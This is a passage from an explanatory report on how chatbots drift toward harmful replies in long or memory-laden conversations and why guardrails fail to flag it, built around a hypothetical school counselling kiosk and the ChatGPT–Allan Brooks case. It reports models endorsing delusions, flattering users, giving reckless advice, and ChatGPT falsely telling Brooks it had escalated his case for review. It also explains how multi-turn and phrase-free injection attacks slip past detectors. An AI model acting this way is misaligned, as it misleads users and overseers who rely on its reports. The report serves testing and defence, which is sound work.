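Jain and colleagues also ran a length control using unrelated factual chats, which raised sycophancy by 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead found a small average decrease. Both results could be right because the studies used different models and filler text, so testers can't use either result to correct for chat length in their own tests.

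Stored memory is a particular problem for input guardrails. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that a user whose beliefs are already in memory doesn't have to repeat them. The user can send a plain question, and the product then adds a stored profile that biases the answer. A guardrail that checks only the user's message misses the profile. Even a guardrail that checks the profile too would find little to flag in a note about someone's job or opinions.

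*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models on tests of sycophancy caused by memory. But the team used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and kept the ones that worked best. The result therefore shows that such combinations exist and affect many models, but not how often ordinary users run into them.

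### Does drift keep growing?

If every turn added a little more drift, long conversations would be dangerous in any product. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift instead settles at a stable level. They compare the model under test with a reference model, GPT-4.1, that has the same conversation history. On each turn, both models assign a probability to every possible next token. If *q* is the test model's distribution and *p* the reference model's, the divergence on turn *t* is

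*D*ₜ = Σ *q*ₜ(*y*) ln [*q*ₜ(*y*) / *p*ₜ(*y*)],

summed over all tokens *y*. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two models agree completely, and it grows as the test model favours tokens that the reference model considers unlikely.

The team tested three small or older open models, the largest being Llama-3.1-70B. In one task, a model rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules, such as a formal tone and exactly three bullet points, while the user kept making requests that conflicted with those rules. In the other, the models played customers who were shopping or booking flights. In both tasks, the divergence fluctuated but didn't keep rising.

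To estimate where it settles, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *b* *D*ₜ.

The change is zero when *D* = −*a*/*b*, which is about 20.4 for Llama-3.1-8B on the rewriting task (*a* = 29.2, *b* = −1.43). The team interprets the negative slope *b* as a force that pulls the model back. But values that vary randomly around a fixed average also give a slope near −1, because a high value is usually followed by a lower one. The slopes without reminders range from −0.96 to −1.43, so they are weak evidence for such a force.

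One of the fits contradicts the theory. In the equation, each turn multiplies the distance from the settling level by 1 + *b*. When the researchers reminded Llama-3.1-8B of its instructions, *b* was −2.44, so each turn would multiply the distance by −1.44 and the swings would grow. The most likely explanation is that eight turns are too few to estimate the slope well. The simpler finding, that divergence did not build up over these short conversations, still holds.

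A low divergence doesn't show that a long counselling conversation is safe, because the reference model is given the same history and the measure can't detect drift that the two models share. Suppose the kiosk is completing the sentence "You can rely on…", and the only options are "someone" and "nobody". If the reference model gives these words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the test model gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.51. But if a run of bleak stories has moved both models to 0.5 each, the divergence is zero, even though both now give worse advice.

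The divergence measure also ignores the direction of a shift. If the reference model outputs "someone" and "nobody" 50% of the time each, a test model that outputs "someone" 90% of the time has the same divergence, 0.37, as one that outputs "nobody" 90% of the time. Dongre and colleagues call their measure a proxy and leave safety-critical settings to future work.

Their reminders are still of practical interest because Yu and colleagues proposed something similar for drift caused by stories but didn't test it. In the customer task, restating the goal on turns 4 and 7 reduced average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised another model's ratings of how well the replies fitted the goal by about half a point or more on a five-point scale. In the rewriting task, however, the estimated level for Llama-3.1-70B rose slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7.

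Newer evidence gives some support for levelling off. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns, and each model's replies tended to end up in a characteristic region. They located these regions from the meaning and style of the text, so a region could contain good or bad advice.

*Model vs. User* (2026) tracked how strongly three models expressed a value over ten turns and found no common pattern. The value dropped sharply by turn 2 and stayed low in one model, declined steadily in Llama-70B, and held roughly level in Llama-8B.

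The best evidence that longer chats can make models' replies more harmful comes from real conversations. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They replayed parts of these conversations to newer models and scored each new reply. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with a short history and 41.1% of the time when the history included 350 more earlier messages.

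Those extra messages contain more of a troubled conversation, including another chatbot's replies, so the effect isn't due to length alone. For GPT-5.4, the team tried to isolate the effect of length by accounting for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. Each additional 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's delusion, by about 4 points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4 points. Sycophancy did not clearly change.

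The two sides of the dispute are measuring different things. A model's distance from a reference can be stable over eight turns of rewriting while its replies to a suicidal user get worse over hundreds of messages. Drift that levels off is also still a problem if the model's behavior at that level is harmful. A product team needs to know how the model behaves in chats as long as the ones its users have.

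### The same bad advice, presented in two ways

Companies often put example answers in a model's context to show it how to respond, and they also add documents for it to consult. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters if a text is used as an example answer or as a document.

They took eight pieces of reckless financial advice and gave them to Gemini 3.1 Pro in two forms. In one, each piece answered a user's question, and the prompt ended with a new question and an empty space for the next answer. In the other, the same answers appeared as document excerpts. They then asked 64 questions from a standard set, most of them unrelated to finance, and repeated the experiment with ten different sets of advice.

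A judge model scored 30.6% of the replies as misaligned, meaning clearly harmful or contrary to human values, when the advice appeared as examples, compared with 0.6% when it appeared as documents. The results were similar for reckless advice about extreme sports, at 32.3% and 0.8%. When asked about feeling isolated after moving abroad, the model given examples recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family back home, while the model given documents suggested learning a few phrases and building a community.

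The two prompts differ in several ways, so the team changed one feature at a time. Question-and-answer formatting had almost no effect when the prompt labelled the pairs as bad examples or case reports. With the documents, telling the model to continue in the same style raised the share of misaligned replies from 0% to 68.0%. The same instruction with sensible advice of matching length produced no misaligned replies. Gemini therefore needed both the bad advice and a cue to continue in the same style to give misaligned replies.

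A filter that scores only the eight answers can't distinguish these cases, although the risk differs by a factor of about 50. If its threshold is low enough to block the dangerous version, it will also block documents that a model could have read safely. To distinguish them, the filter also needs information about whether the product presents the text as an example to follow, one of the model's earlier replies, or a source to consult.

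This experiment only partly fits the subject, because its context is openly harmful advice that a guardrail with a suitable policy could flag. But a violence or self-harm category wouldn't cover reckless investment advice, so many guardrails might still let it through.

Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap, 10.9% against 0%, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. The tests of those last three used only about 32 replies per condition, and a model that misbehaved 10% of the time could occasionally show no misbehavior in 32 replies. Still, an effect as large as Gemini's would almost certainly have shown up.

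Liu and colleagues also put the bad advice into earlier turns of a conversation, presented as either the model's own replies or results from a software tool, and then asked the model to continue the pattern. With the financial advice, Gemini gave misaligned replies 52.4% of the time when the advice was presented as its own replies and 44.8% when it was presented as tool results. The source made a bigger difference for Grok, whose rates were 35.2% with its own supposed replies and 1.0% with tool results.

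The team wrote user messages that told Gemini to copy the bad advice. They then added a system message, which takes priority over user messages, saying that the material was untrusted evidence. The share of misaligned responses fell from 40–56% to zero. They didn't test this precaution against attackers who adapt to it, and labeling documents as untrusted might not help with a pupil's own account of a bad week.

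### What to vary in a test

For the school kiosk, a tester could vary five things:

| What varies | Settings to compare |
|---|---|
| Length | no earlier messages, then 20, 100 and 350 |
| Topic | bullying, schoolwork, an unrelated hobby |
| Framing | material to consult, or a pattern to follow |
| Source | the pupil's messages, the model's earlier replies, a document, a stored profile |
| Model | the current model and its planned replacement |

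Testing every combination would take 192 conditions. With 40 requests and five replies to each, that is 38,400 replies. Starting from one typical condition and changing one thing at a time needs only 11 conditions, or 2,200 replies.

The smaller design misses effects that appear only in combination, so a few combinations that earlier work makes plausible are worth adding. Length and topic are the obvious pair, because *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) found that longer conversations were mostly neutral or helpful for accuracy, but that Qwen2.5 became less accurate and more confident as misleading conversations got longer. A stored profile should also be tested both right before the request and with a long chat in between.

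Testers shouldn't assume that the longest context causes the most misalignment. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, Gemini gave misaligned answers about 40% of the time after two to eight bad financial examples, but only 7.8% of the time after 64. The test used a single set of examples, so something other than their number might explain the decline, but a test run only at 64 examples would have missed most of the problem.

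*Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that politically loaded terms in a question moved models towards the side that uses them, even when the substance of the question stayed the same. The tester should therefore use several wordings of the request across the whole set.

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) provides a good comparison for testing stored memory. It gives a model the same question with no history, with the full chat, and with only the notes that a commercial memory system extracted from that chat. If the model does worst with only the notes, the problem lies in what the memory system keeps or leaves out.

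The simplest way to test long chats is to take a fixed transcript, ask the model for a reply at several points, and never feed those replies back in, as Moore and colleagues did. This makes models easy to compare, but it leaves out the feedback loop of a live conversation, where one bleak reply can lead the user to write something bleaker. It can also make a model look worse than it is, because the transcript may contain bad replies the model would never have given. A few live conversations with simulated users would show whether either problem matters.

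The tester should repeat all of these tests whenever the model changes, even if the new model is larger. In Moore and colleagues' replays, Claude Haiku 4.5 showed inappropriate relationship behaviour, such as expressing romantic attachment to the user, in 13.6% of its scored replies. The larger and newer Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 27.0%.

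## Finding out why the guardrail stays silent

Suppose a paired test shows that the school's kiosk gives worse advice after bleak stories, and that the guardrail flags almost none of those conversations. There are four likely explanations. The guardrail may receive too little of the conversation, its policy may not cover this kind of harm, it may have been trained to recognise only explicit attacks, or the surrounding text may be interfering with its classifications. Each problem needs a different fix, and several can occur in the same product.

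### The guardrail receives too little of the conversation

If a guardrail scores each message separately, thirty messages that score 0.1 each will never reach a threshold of 0.5, even if together they have turned the model's advice bleak.

Sometimes a guardrail ignores earlier messages by accident. *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, a bug report for the widely used website system Drupal, describes two guardrails, one that searches for text patterns and one that keeps a chat on approved topics. Both receive the full chat history but check only the last message.

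Other products let developers choose how much text a guardrail checks. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, has an option to check only the latest user message, which can improve performance and cut costs in long chats. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* explains how developers who use Amazon's guardrails can mark the passages to check. In one example, a check on whether an answer matches its sources covers only the marked passages, while a word filter covers everything. A single product can therefore inspect different amounts of text for different kinds of harm.

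OpenAI's jailbreak check for developers analyses up to the last 10 turns by default, so on turn 30 at the kiosk it would leave out roughly the first 20. Its result includes the text it analysed and shows whether it used earlier turns, so a tester can see what it received.

Many guard models can accept more context than products send them. Mishra and colleagues point out that Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard (a family of open guard models) both accept multi-turn chats. If a product sends such a model only the last message, the developer can include earlier messages without replacing the model.

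But more text doesn't always help. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) disguised harmful requests by replacing the telling words with innocent ones, then spread each request over several messages. They tested two guardrails, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and a simple "judge" of their own, which asks a language model to classify messages as harmless or as one of four kinds of harm. They ran each guardrail with and without access to the earlier conversation. The table also shows how often the guardrails flagged harmless conversations that used the same word-swapping.

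| Guardrail and its model | Attacks missed without history | Attacks missed with history | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo, GPT-3.5 | 45.5% | 62.2% | 0% |
| Judge, GPT-3.5 | 5.2% | 17.5% | 6.4% |
| NeMo, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 96.1% |
| Judge, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

With GPT-3.5, both guardrails missed more attacks when they had the history. With GPT-4, they caught every attack with or without it, so the test can't show whether the history helped. The judge's perfect score with GPT-4 is much more impressive than NeMo's, which means little because NeMo also flagged nearly every harmless conversation.

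These attacks also differ from drift because each one contains a disguised request. Broomfield and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the guardrail flagged any message in it, but a pupil's conversation may contain no disguised request to flag.

Later results are mixed too. Wang and colleagues tested three guardrails that read the prompt together with the reply. The guardrails let through 11% to 22% of ActorAttack attacks and at least 95% of attacks by X-Teaming, a multi-turn method that adapts as it goes. Mishra and colleagues gave two guard models full transcripts of human-written conversations. Qwen3Guard separated harmful conversations from harmless ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997, while a small version of Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695. Sending the whole conversation is therefore worth trying, but how much it helps depends on the guard model.

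### The harm policy doesn't cover it

OpenAI's moderation categories leave out advice to stop looking for help, and other lists have the same gap. The 13 categories in *ExpGuard* (2026), a guardrail for specialised fields, include violence, hate speech, self-harm, fraud, "unqualified professional advice" and harmful misinformation. "Most people only watch from a distance" is closer to a gloomy opinion than a false fact, so it fits the misinformation category only loosely.

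OpenAI's jailbreak check has a similar limit. It looks for deception and manipulation, including emotional manipulation and requests that escalate over several turns, so a truthful account of bullying shouldn't trigger it.

The best evidence from counselling is *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested three moderation systems on 258 transcripts of human counselling, 154 of high quality and 104 of low quality. OpenAI's moderation service caught 9% of the harmful counsellor responses, Google's ShieldGemma caught 3%, and Llama Guard 3 caught 34%.

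Llama Guard's result looks much better than the others, but it isn't. Kim and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the true-positive rate and the share of harmless cases that a system correctly leaves alone. The false-positive rate follows from the two numbers they give:

false-positive rate = 1 + true-positive rate − 2 × balanced accuracy.

For Llama Guard, this is 1 + 0.343 − 2 × 0.509, or about 33%. It flagged harmless responses almost as often as harmful ones. About 90% of its flags came from a category called "Specialized Advice", which covers financial, medical and legal advice. Counsellors give advice all the time, so a category this broad doesn't help much in finding bad counselling.

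The audit doesn't fully establish that missing categories caused the low detection rates. Kim and colleagues describe their human labels both as following OpenAI's harm categories and as marking responses that were toxic or inappropriate in counselling. If the labels followed OpenAI's categories, OpenAI's service missed harms that its policy covers. To tell which explanation is right, a tester has to change the policy and keep the text the same.

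This test needs a guardrail that takes its policy as text, such as Llama Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard. *Defensive M2S* (2026) also mentions ShieldLM, which accepts custom rules. Kim and colleagues tried giving the systems one another's category definitions, but classifiers such as OpenAI's moderation service still used their fixed lists. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) presents a much newer guardrail with the same limit. It scores text for 14 kinds of harm and takes no written policy.

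### The guardrail has learned what attacks look like

If the harmful examples in a classifier's training data are explicit attacks, it may learn to rely on certain phrases and never learn to recognise the harm itself.

In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) tested this with prompt injection, where someone inserts text to make a product follow their instructions instead of the developer's. They wrote attacks for six kinds of product, including a shopping assistant and a Python helper. Each attack began with an ordinary request for that product and then made a malicious one, without the stock phrases that detectors tend to rely on. They also wrote harmless prompts that contained such phrases.

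For five of the six products, a detector called InjecGuard was almost always wrong, missing at least 98% of the attacks and flagging at least 98% of the harmless prompts. For the sixth, the Python helper, it missed 36% of attacks and flagged under 1% of harmless prompts. Another detector, Fmops, never flagged anything. Meta's Prompt Guard caught every attack, but for five products it also flagged more than 99% of the harmless prompts.

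These rates show that some detectors rely heavily on stock phrases. They don't predict how the detectors would do on ordinary messages, because Kholkar and Ahuja chose the wording to make that reliance cause as many errors as possible. GPT-4o did much better, missing 7% to 16% of attacks and flagging 3% to 13% of harmless prompts, but it may have had an advantage because it also helped write the test prompts.

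Kholkar and Ahuja then trained their own detector, CaptureGuard, on prompts of this kind. On the three products they tried, it missed almost no attacks and wrongly flagged at most about 2% of harmless prompts. But on three outside benchmarks its accuracy was only 55% to 79%, and InjecGuard did better on two of them. So much of the improvement may come from learning features specific to its training prompts.

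Broomfield and colleagues found a similar weakness in their judge. With GPT-3.5, it flagged 6% of harmless conversations, but 77% of conversations with harmless intent that contained toxic words. With GPT-4, the figures were 2% and 36%. The better model relied less on alarming words, but still quite a lot.

It is less certain how far this explains why guardrails fail to flag drift. Kholkar and Ahuja tested single messages, each containing a malicious instruction, and left out content-moderation models such as Llama Guard 3. A pupil's story contains no malicious instruction, so a detector that depends on the wording of such instructions should have even less to detect. This is an inference that a tester should check on the actual guardrail.

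Training can also make a guardrail depend on the format of its input. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) presented each of 1,000 safety cases as a prompt, a reply, a conversation and logs of AI agents at work, then used these to retrain a small version of Qwen3Guard. Across three tests on unfamiliar agent logs and written policies, its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct, rose by an average of 45 points. The original model therefore struggled partly because of the input's format. None of the tests used ordinary long chats, so a product team can't assume the same gain there.

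### The surrounding text interferes

Even a guardrail with the right policy and training can change its verdict when harmless text surrounds the harmful part. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studied products that retrieve documents and add them to the user's question. The paper tested five guardrails (three versions of Llama Guard and two gpt-oss models) on 6,795 harmful questions, with and without five passages from Wikipedia.

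The passages changed 10.9% of the guardrails' verdicts on the questions, with rates for individual guardrails ranging from 3% to 24%. On average, 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. When the guardrails judged replies, the passages changed 8.4% of verdicts. In a manual check of 150 of these changes, 64% were for the worse.

The documents seem to push verdicts towards "safe". They also changed about 14% of verdicts on harmless questions that look risky, mostly by correcting false alarms. One document caused most of the effect, and using up to ten added little. Documents chosen at random also changed verdicts, so the problem isn't limited to documents on the same subject.

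*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) found a much larger effect with longer texts. The researchers hid a piece of unsafe text in neutral Wikipedia passages and tested 15 guardrails, counting strict and lenient settings separately. On average, the guardrails caught 76% of unsafe texts at 256 words but only 25% at about 33,000 words. To test the effect of length alone, the researchers also filled the same space with copies of the unsafe text, and detection fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore comes from dilution, as the unsafe part becomes a smaller share of the text.

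Chen and colleagues traced this inside six of the models by measuring attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input. The unsafe part of the longest texts received between a third and a fifth of the weight it received in the shortest. The drop in detection varied widely between guardrails. WildGuard went from catching 86% of unsafe texts to almost none, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20b went from 84% to 69%.

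Simple fixes did little in She and colleagues' study of retrieved documents. More reasoning reduced the rate of changed verdicts by only 0.5 to 1.5 points in the one model the researchers could test. Telling the guardrails to ignore the documents reduced changes in several cases, but for four of the five input guardrails it made a larger share of the remaining changes harmful. Chen and colleagues had more success splitting the text into chunks and checking each one, which improved the average performance of six guardrails by 22%.

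Chunking a long chat may make a single harmful reply easier to detect, because less surrounding text dilutes it. But the guardrail then inspects each chunk separately, so it may miss drift, where the harm emerges only from the whole conversation. Chunking can therefore bring back the gap that the developer closed by sending the full chat.

### A procedure for telling the causes apart

The tester needs conversations in which the model gave a harmful reply and the guardrail raised no alarm. The paired tests will usually supply some. For each conversation, the tester should:

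1. Look up exactly what text the guardrail received in the product.
2. Score the last user message alone, then the whole conversation up to that message, then the conversation with the model's reply.
3. Score the last message and the reply together, without the earlier conversation.
4. Repeat these four scores under a rewritten policy that describes the harm, such as "discourages the user from seeking help from people who could give it".
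5. Ask people who haven't seen the scores whether the reply is harmful, and whether anything before it should have raised an alarm.

The instructions to the guardrail matter in step 2, since a model may judge only the last message even when it receives the whole conversation. *TRACE* (2026), for example, gives Llama Guard 3 the full conversation and tells it to judge the last message in light of where the conversation is heading. Those instructions refer to steering towards harmful content, so a tester looking for drift that nobody steered would need to adapt them, then use the same wording for every conversation.

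The pattern of scores points to a cause:

| Pattern, when raters find the reply harmful | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Under the current policy, the last message scores low and a longer stretch scores high | The product sends too little text |
| Everything scores low under the current policy, but something scores high under the rewritten one | The policy lacks a category |
| The last message with the reply scores high, but the full conversation with the reply scores low | The surrounding text interferes |
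| Everything scores low under both policies | The guardrail has probably not learned to recognise this harm |

The last diagnosis is the least certain, because it relies on ruling out the others. The tester can check it by rewriting the reply more bluntly without changing its meaning. If the guardrail flags "Never ask anyone for help" but not "It may be safer to stop expecting help", it probably depends on explicit wording. If it flags neither, the guard model may be too weak to apply the policy.

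Two invented cases show how this works. In the first, a pupil has spent 30 turns telling the school's kiosk about being bullied and asks whether to tell a teacher. The kiosk replies that teachers rarely do anything and that keeping quiet is safer. In the second, a wellness app has added 20 nutrition articles to the context. A user wants to fit into a suit by Saturday, and the app recommends eating nothing for five days, although its policy already forbids encouraging dangerous diets. In both cases, three raters find the reply harmful and see nothing alarming before it. The guardrail's threshold is 0.5.

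| Text scored | Kiosk, current policy | Kiosk, rewritten policy | App, current policy | App, rewritten policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last message alone | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Whole conversation | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Conversation with reply | 0.11 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Last message with reply | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The same reply scores 0.11 under the kiosk's policy and 0.82 under the new one, so the kiosk's policy lacks a category for this harm. Adding the category won't be enough if the school uses an input guardrail, because the conversation without the reply scores 0.15 even under the new policy. The school also has to check replies, or find a classifier that can recognise a conversation likely to lead to a harmful reply.

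The app has a different problem. Its guardrail detects the dangerous advice under the current policy, scoring it 0.77, but the score falls to 0.21 when the input also includes the articles. Rewriting the policy barely helps. The developer could score both the last turn alone and the full conversation, and raise an alarm if either score is high. This creates two chances for a false alarm, so the developer should measure the combined false-positive rate. Replacing the articles with neutral text of the same length would show whether the drop depends on their subject.

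### Mistakes that would spoil the diagnosis

Using a single threshold for all the scores can be misleading. Pham and colleagues measured the average gap between guardrails' confidence and their accuracy, and for every public guardrail they tested, it exceeded 30 percentage points on at least one unfamiliar format. A score of 0.5 for a message may therefore mean something quite different from a score of 0.5 for a whole conversation. The tester can instead run a set of harmless conversations through each version of the test and set each version's threshold to flag the same small share of them, say 5%.

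Small differences in score may also mean very little. Ovalle and colleagues found that the verdict probabilities of prompted reasoning models cluster near 0 or 1. With such a model, a tester learns more by counting how many of 40 conversations change verdict than by comparing the exact scores within one.

If the product's guardrail can't read a policy, the tester has to use a second model to test the rewritten policy. It is important to run that model under the old policy too, because otherwise a rise from 0.11 to 0.82 could come entirely from the better model rather than the new category.

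Human ratings also need some care. Two annotators independently labelled the first 25 low-quality transcripts for Kim and colleagues, and their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People will disagree about some conversations that look like guardrail failures, so each conversation needs at least two raters. If most raters think the reply is fine, the guardrail may be right not to flag it.

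The tester should also try the rewritten policy on good replies, which the paired test provides in its no-story condition. If the new category flags "You could tell your teacher, or a parent if that feels easier" as often as it flags the harmful advice, it has the same fault as Llama Guard's "Specialized Advice" category. The tester should then narrow the wording before trusting the 0.82.

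## Looking for the gap in real conversations: the case of ChatGPT

Paired tests can show that a product drifts and that its guardrail misses the drift, but they can't show whether real users have run into the problem. Finding that out requires reading real conversations. ChatGPT is a well-documented case because several users gave researchers their transcripts and OpenAI has published accounts of what went wrong and what it changed.

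### Two failures that OpenAI acknowledged

OpenAI's statement *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) describes two ways ChatGPT had failed people in distress. In the first, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows longer. ChatGPT might correctly recommend a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented.

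The second failure is in the classifiers that check ChatGPT's replies and block those that break its rules. They sometimes let a reply through because they scored its severity too low, and OpenAI planned to adjust the classifiers' thresholds.

A better threshold would block more bad replies, but the model would still produce them. The first failure is contextual drift in the model's trained behaviour, which would happen even without a filter. OpenAI didn't say how often the two failures coincided, or whether the classifiers also did worse in long conversations. So its statement shows that a deployed product drifted, but not how much of the drift the filters missed.

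One of OpenAI's examples resembles the school kiosk. A user who hasn't slept for two nights enthusiastically says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and could reinforce the belief just by asking curious questions. The user has requested nothing harmful, and a filter probably wouldn't flag ChatGPT's questions.

### The Brooks transcripts

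In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential and that the fate of the world depended on him. Brooks had no history of mental illness. The conversation lasted 300 hours, Nolan reported in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (2025). Brooks broke free of the delusion after about three weeks, with help from Google's Gemini.

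Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, got Brooks's permission to analyse the transcripts, which run to more than a million words. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to report security vulnerabilities to the US National Security Agency.

Adler then ran safety classifiers on some of the conversations. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had developed these classifiers to study emotional wellbeing among ChatGPT users and released them publicly in March 2025. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* reports that in one sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness.

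The classifiers found these signs repeatedly in ChatGPT's replies, so no single reply had to be shocking.

However, Adler's published figures don't include the share of replies that the same classifiers would flag in a long, harmless conversation. That share could be high, because chatbots often agree with people and praise them. Without this false-positive rate, it isn't clear how useful an alarm based on these classifiers would be.

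Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers capable of detecting the problem, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". He was describing a failure to act on a signal rather than a failure to detect the problem. But OpenAI had called the MIT project a first step and made no commitment to use the tools in practice, and Futurism noted that the company hadn't said whether it was using them. Adler's audit can't show whether nobody ran the classifiers on live conversations or whether they ran and nobody looked at the results. In either case, a more accurate classifier wouldn't have helped Brooks unless someone had connected it to a response.

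OpenAI's failure to act is much clearer in how it handled Brooks's own reports. He wrote to its support team about severe psychological harm and offered full transcripts. The team's first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT uses for him. When he asked for the case to go to the safety or legal team, he got a general message about AI errors. He then sent files of excerpts but saw no sign that anyone had read them.

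ChatGPT had meanwhile told him, falsely, that it had escalated the conversation and marked it for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger a review or see whether an automatic system has flagged anything. An auditor should therefore check the system's records for flags instead of asking the model.

A lawsuit alleges a third kind of failure. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him target her. She alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and deactivated it, and that a safety team member decided the next day that this was a mistake. If that is right, the automated system detected a problem and acted on it, but human review reversed the action.

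### What changed in October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports on an update to GPT-5 made with help from more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI wrote guidelines for three kinds of sensitive conversation and counted a reply as undesired if it didn't fully follow them.

| Measure | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
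|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired replies in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall from GPT-4o, as judged by experts | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated test score, old and new GPT-5 | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |

Santa Clara University puts ChatGPT's users at 800 million a week, so even 0.15% of them is about 1.2 million people.

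The automated test results look much better than the experts' ratings. In the first column, the share of replies that failed the automated test fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, while the experts found a drop of only 39%. The two comparisons use different conversations and different older models, so the drops needn't match. But the experts compared the update with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already described as worse than the first GPT-5 in mental health emergencies, so one would expect the experts to find the larger drop.

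One possible explanation is that OpenAI used the same guidelines to train the model and to score it. The model may have become better at following the guidelines than at giving replies that clinicians approve of. Disagreement among the experts could also have shrunk the measured difference, since they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations, based on a new set of difficult cases. The results it presents are for conversations in which the user asks for suicide or self-harm instructions. This important test checks whether the model keeps refusing an explicit request. A model could pass it and still tell someone like Brooks for three weeks that he is a genius.

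Georgetown Law (2025) criticised OpenAI for not describing its method in detail and not committing to regular updates. Adler has also warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish results that reflect well on them. Neither point shows the figures are wrong. A bigger limitation for finding drift is that the figures count users in distress and replies that break the guidelines, but not conversations in which the replies got worse over time.

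### Safety summaries

By April 2026, OpenAI had described in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) how it handles possible violations. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools flag an account or a conversation. Trained reviewers then consider the flagged part together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the case, escalate it, or find a violation that leads to a ban.

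This process mainly deals with violence, and the reviewers ask whether the user has broken a rule or may hurt someone. Brooks hadn't broken any rules. Because the process is built to judge users, it has no obvious way to handle a conversation in which the model's replies are the problem.

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, short factual notes that tell the model about warning signs in a user's earlier conversations. Suppose someone writes on Monday about wanting to hurt a former colleague, and on Thursday opens a new chat to ask when the colleague's office closes. The second question looks ordinary on its own. With a note about Monday's message, ChatGPT can decline to help or try to calm the person down.

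A separate model, trained for safety reasoning, writes the notes. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern, so they don't serve as a general memory of the user. Mental health experts advised on when to create a note, how much earlier conversation it should cover and how long it should stay relevant. OpenAI hasn't said how long it keeps the notes or exactly what triggers one.

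The summaries help when the model lacks information that would change its answer. With drift, the model often already has the whole conversation, and that conversation has changed its behaviour. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to recognise warning signs that build up within one conversation, which is closer to a remedy for drift.

OpenAI tested the updates on difficult conversations written to imitate high-risk situations. The table shows how much the model's rate of safe replies improved.

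| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates or say whether the improvements are relative or in percentage points. If the model had replied safely 40% of the time, a relative improvement of 50% would bring it to 60%, while 50 points would bring it to 90%. The results also combine the effects of the summaries with those of new training and new policies.

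The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower score matters because a false summary could make ChatGPT suspicious of an innocent person. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without summaries, so the summaries probably don't make ChatGPT noticeably overcautious, though OpenAI gave no false-positive rate.

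The summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Brooks's belief in his formula would probably have fallen outside that scope, and so would the case of a pupil whom the kiosk gradually persuades not to seek help.

### Outside tests and court filings

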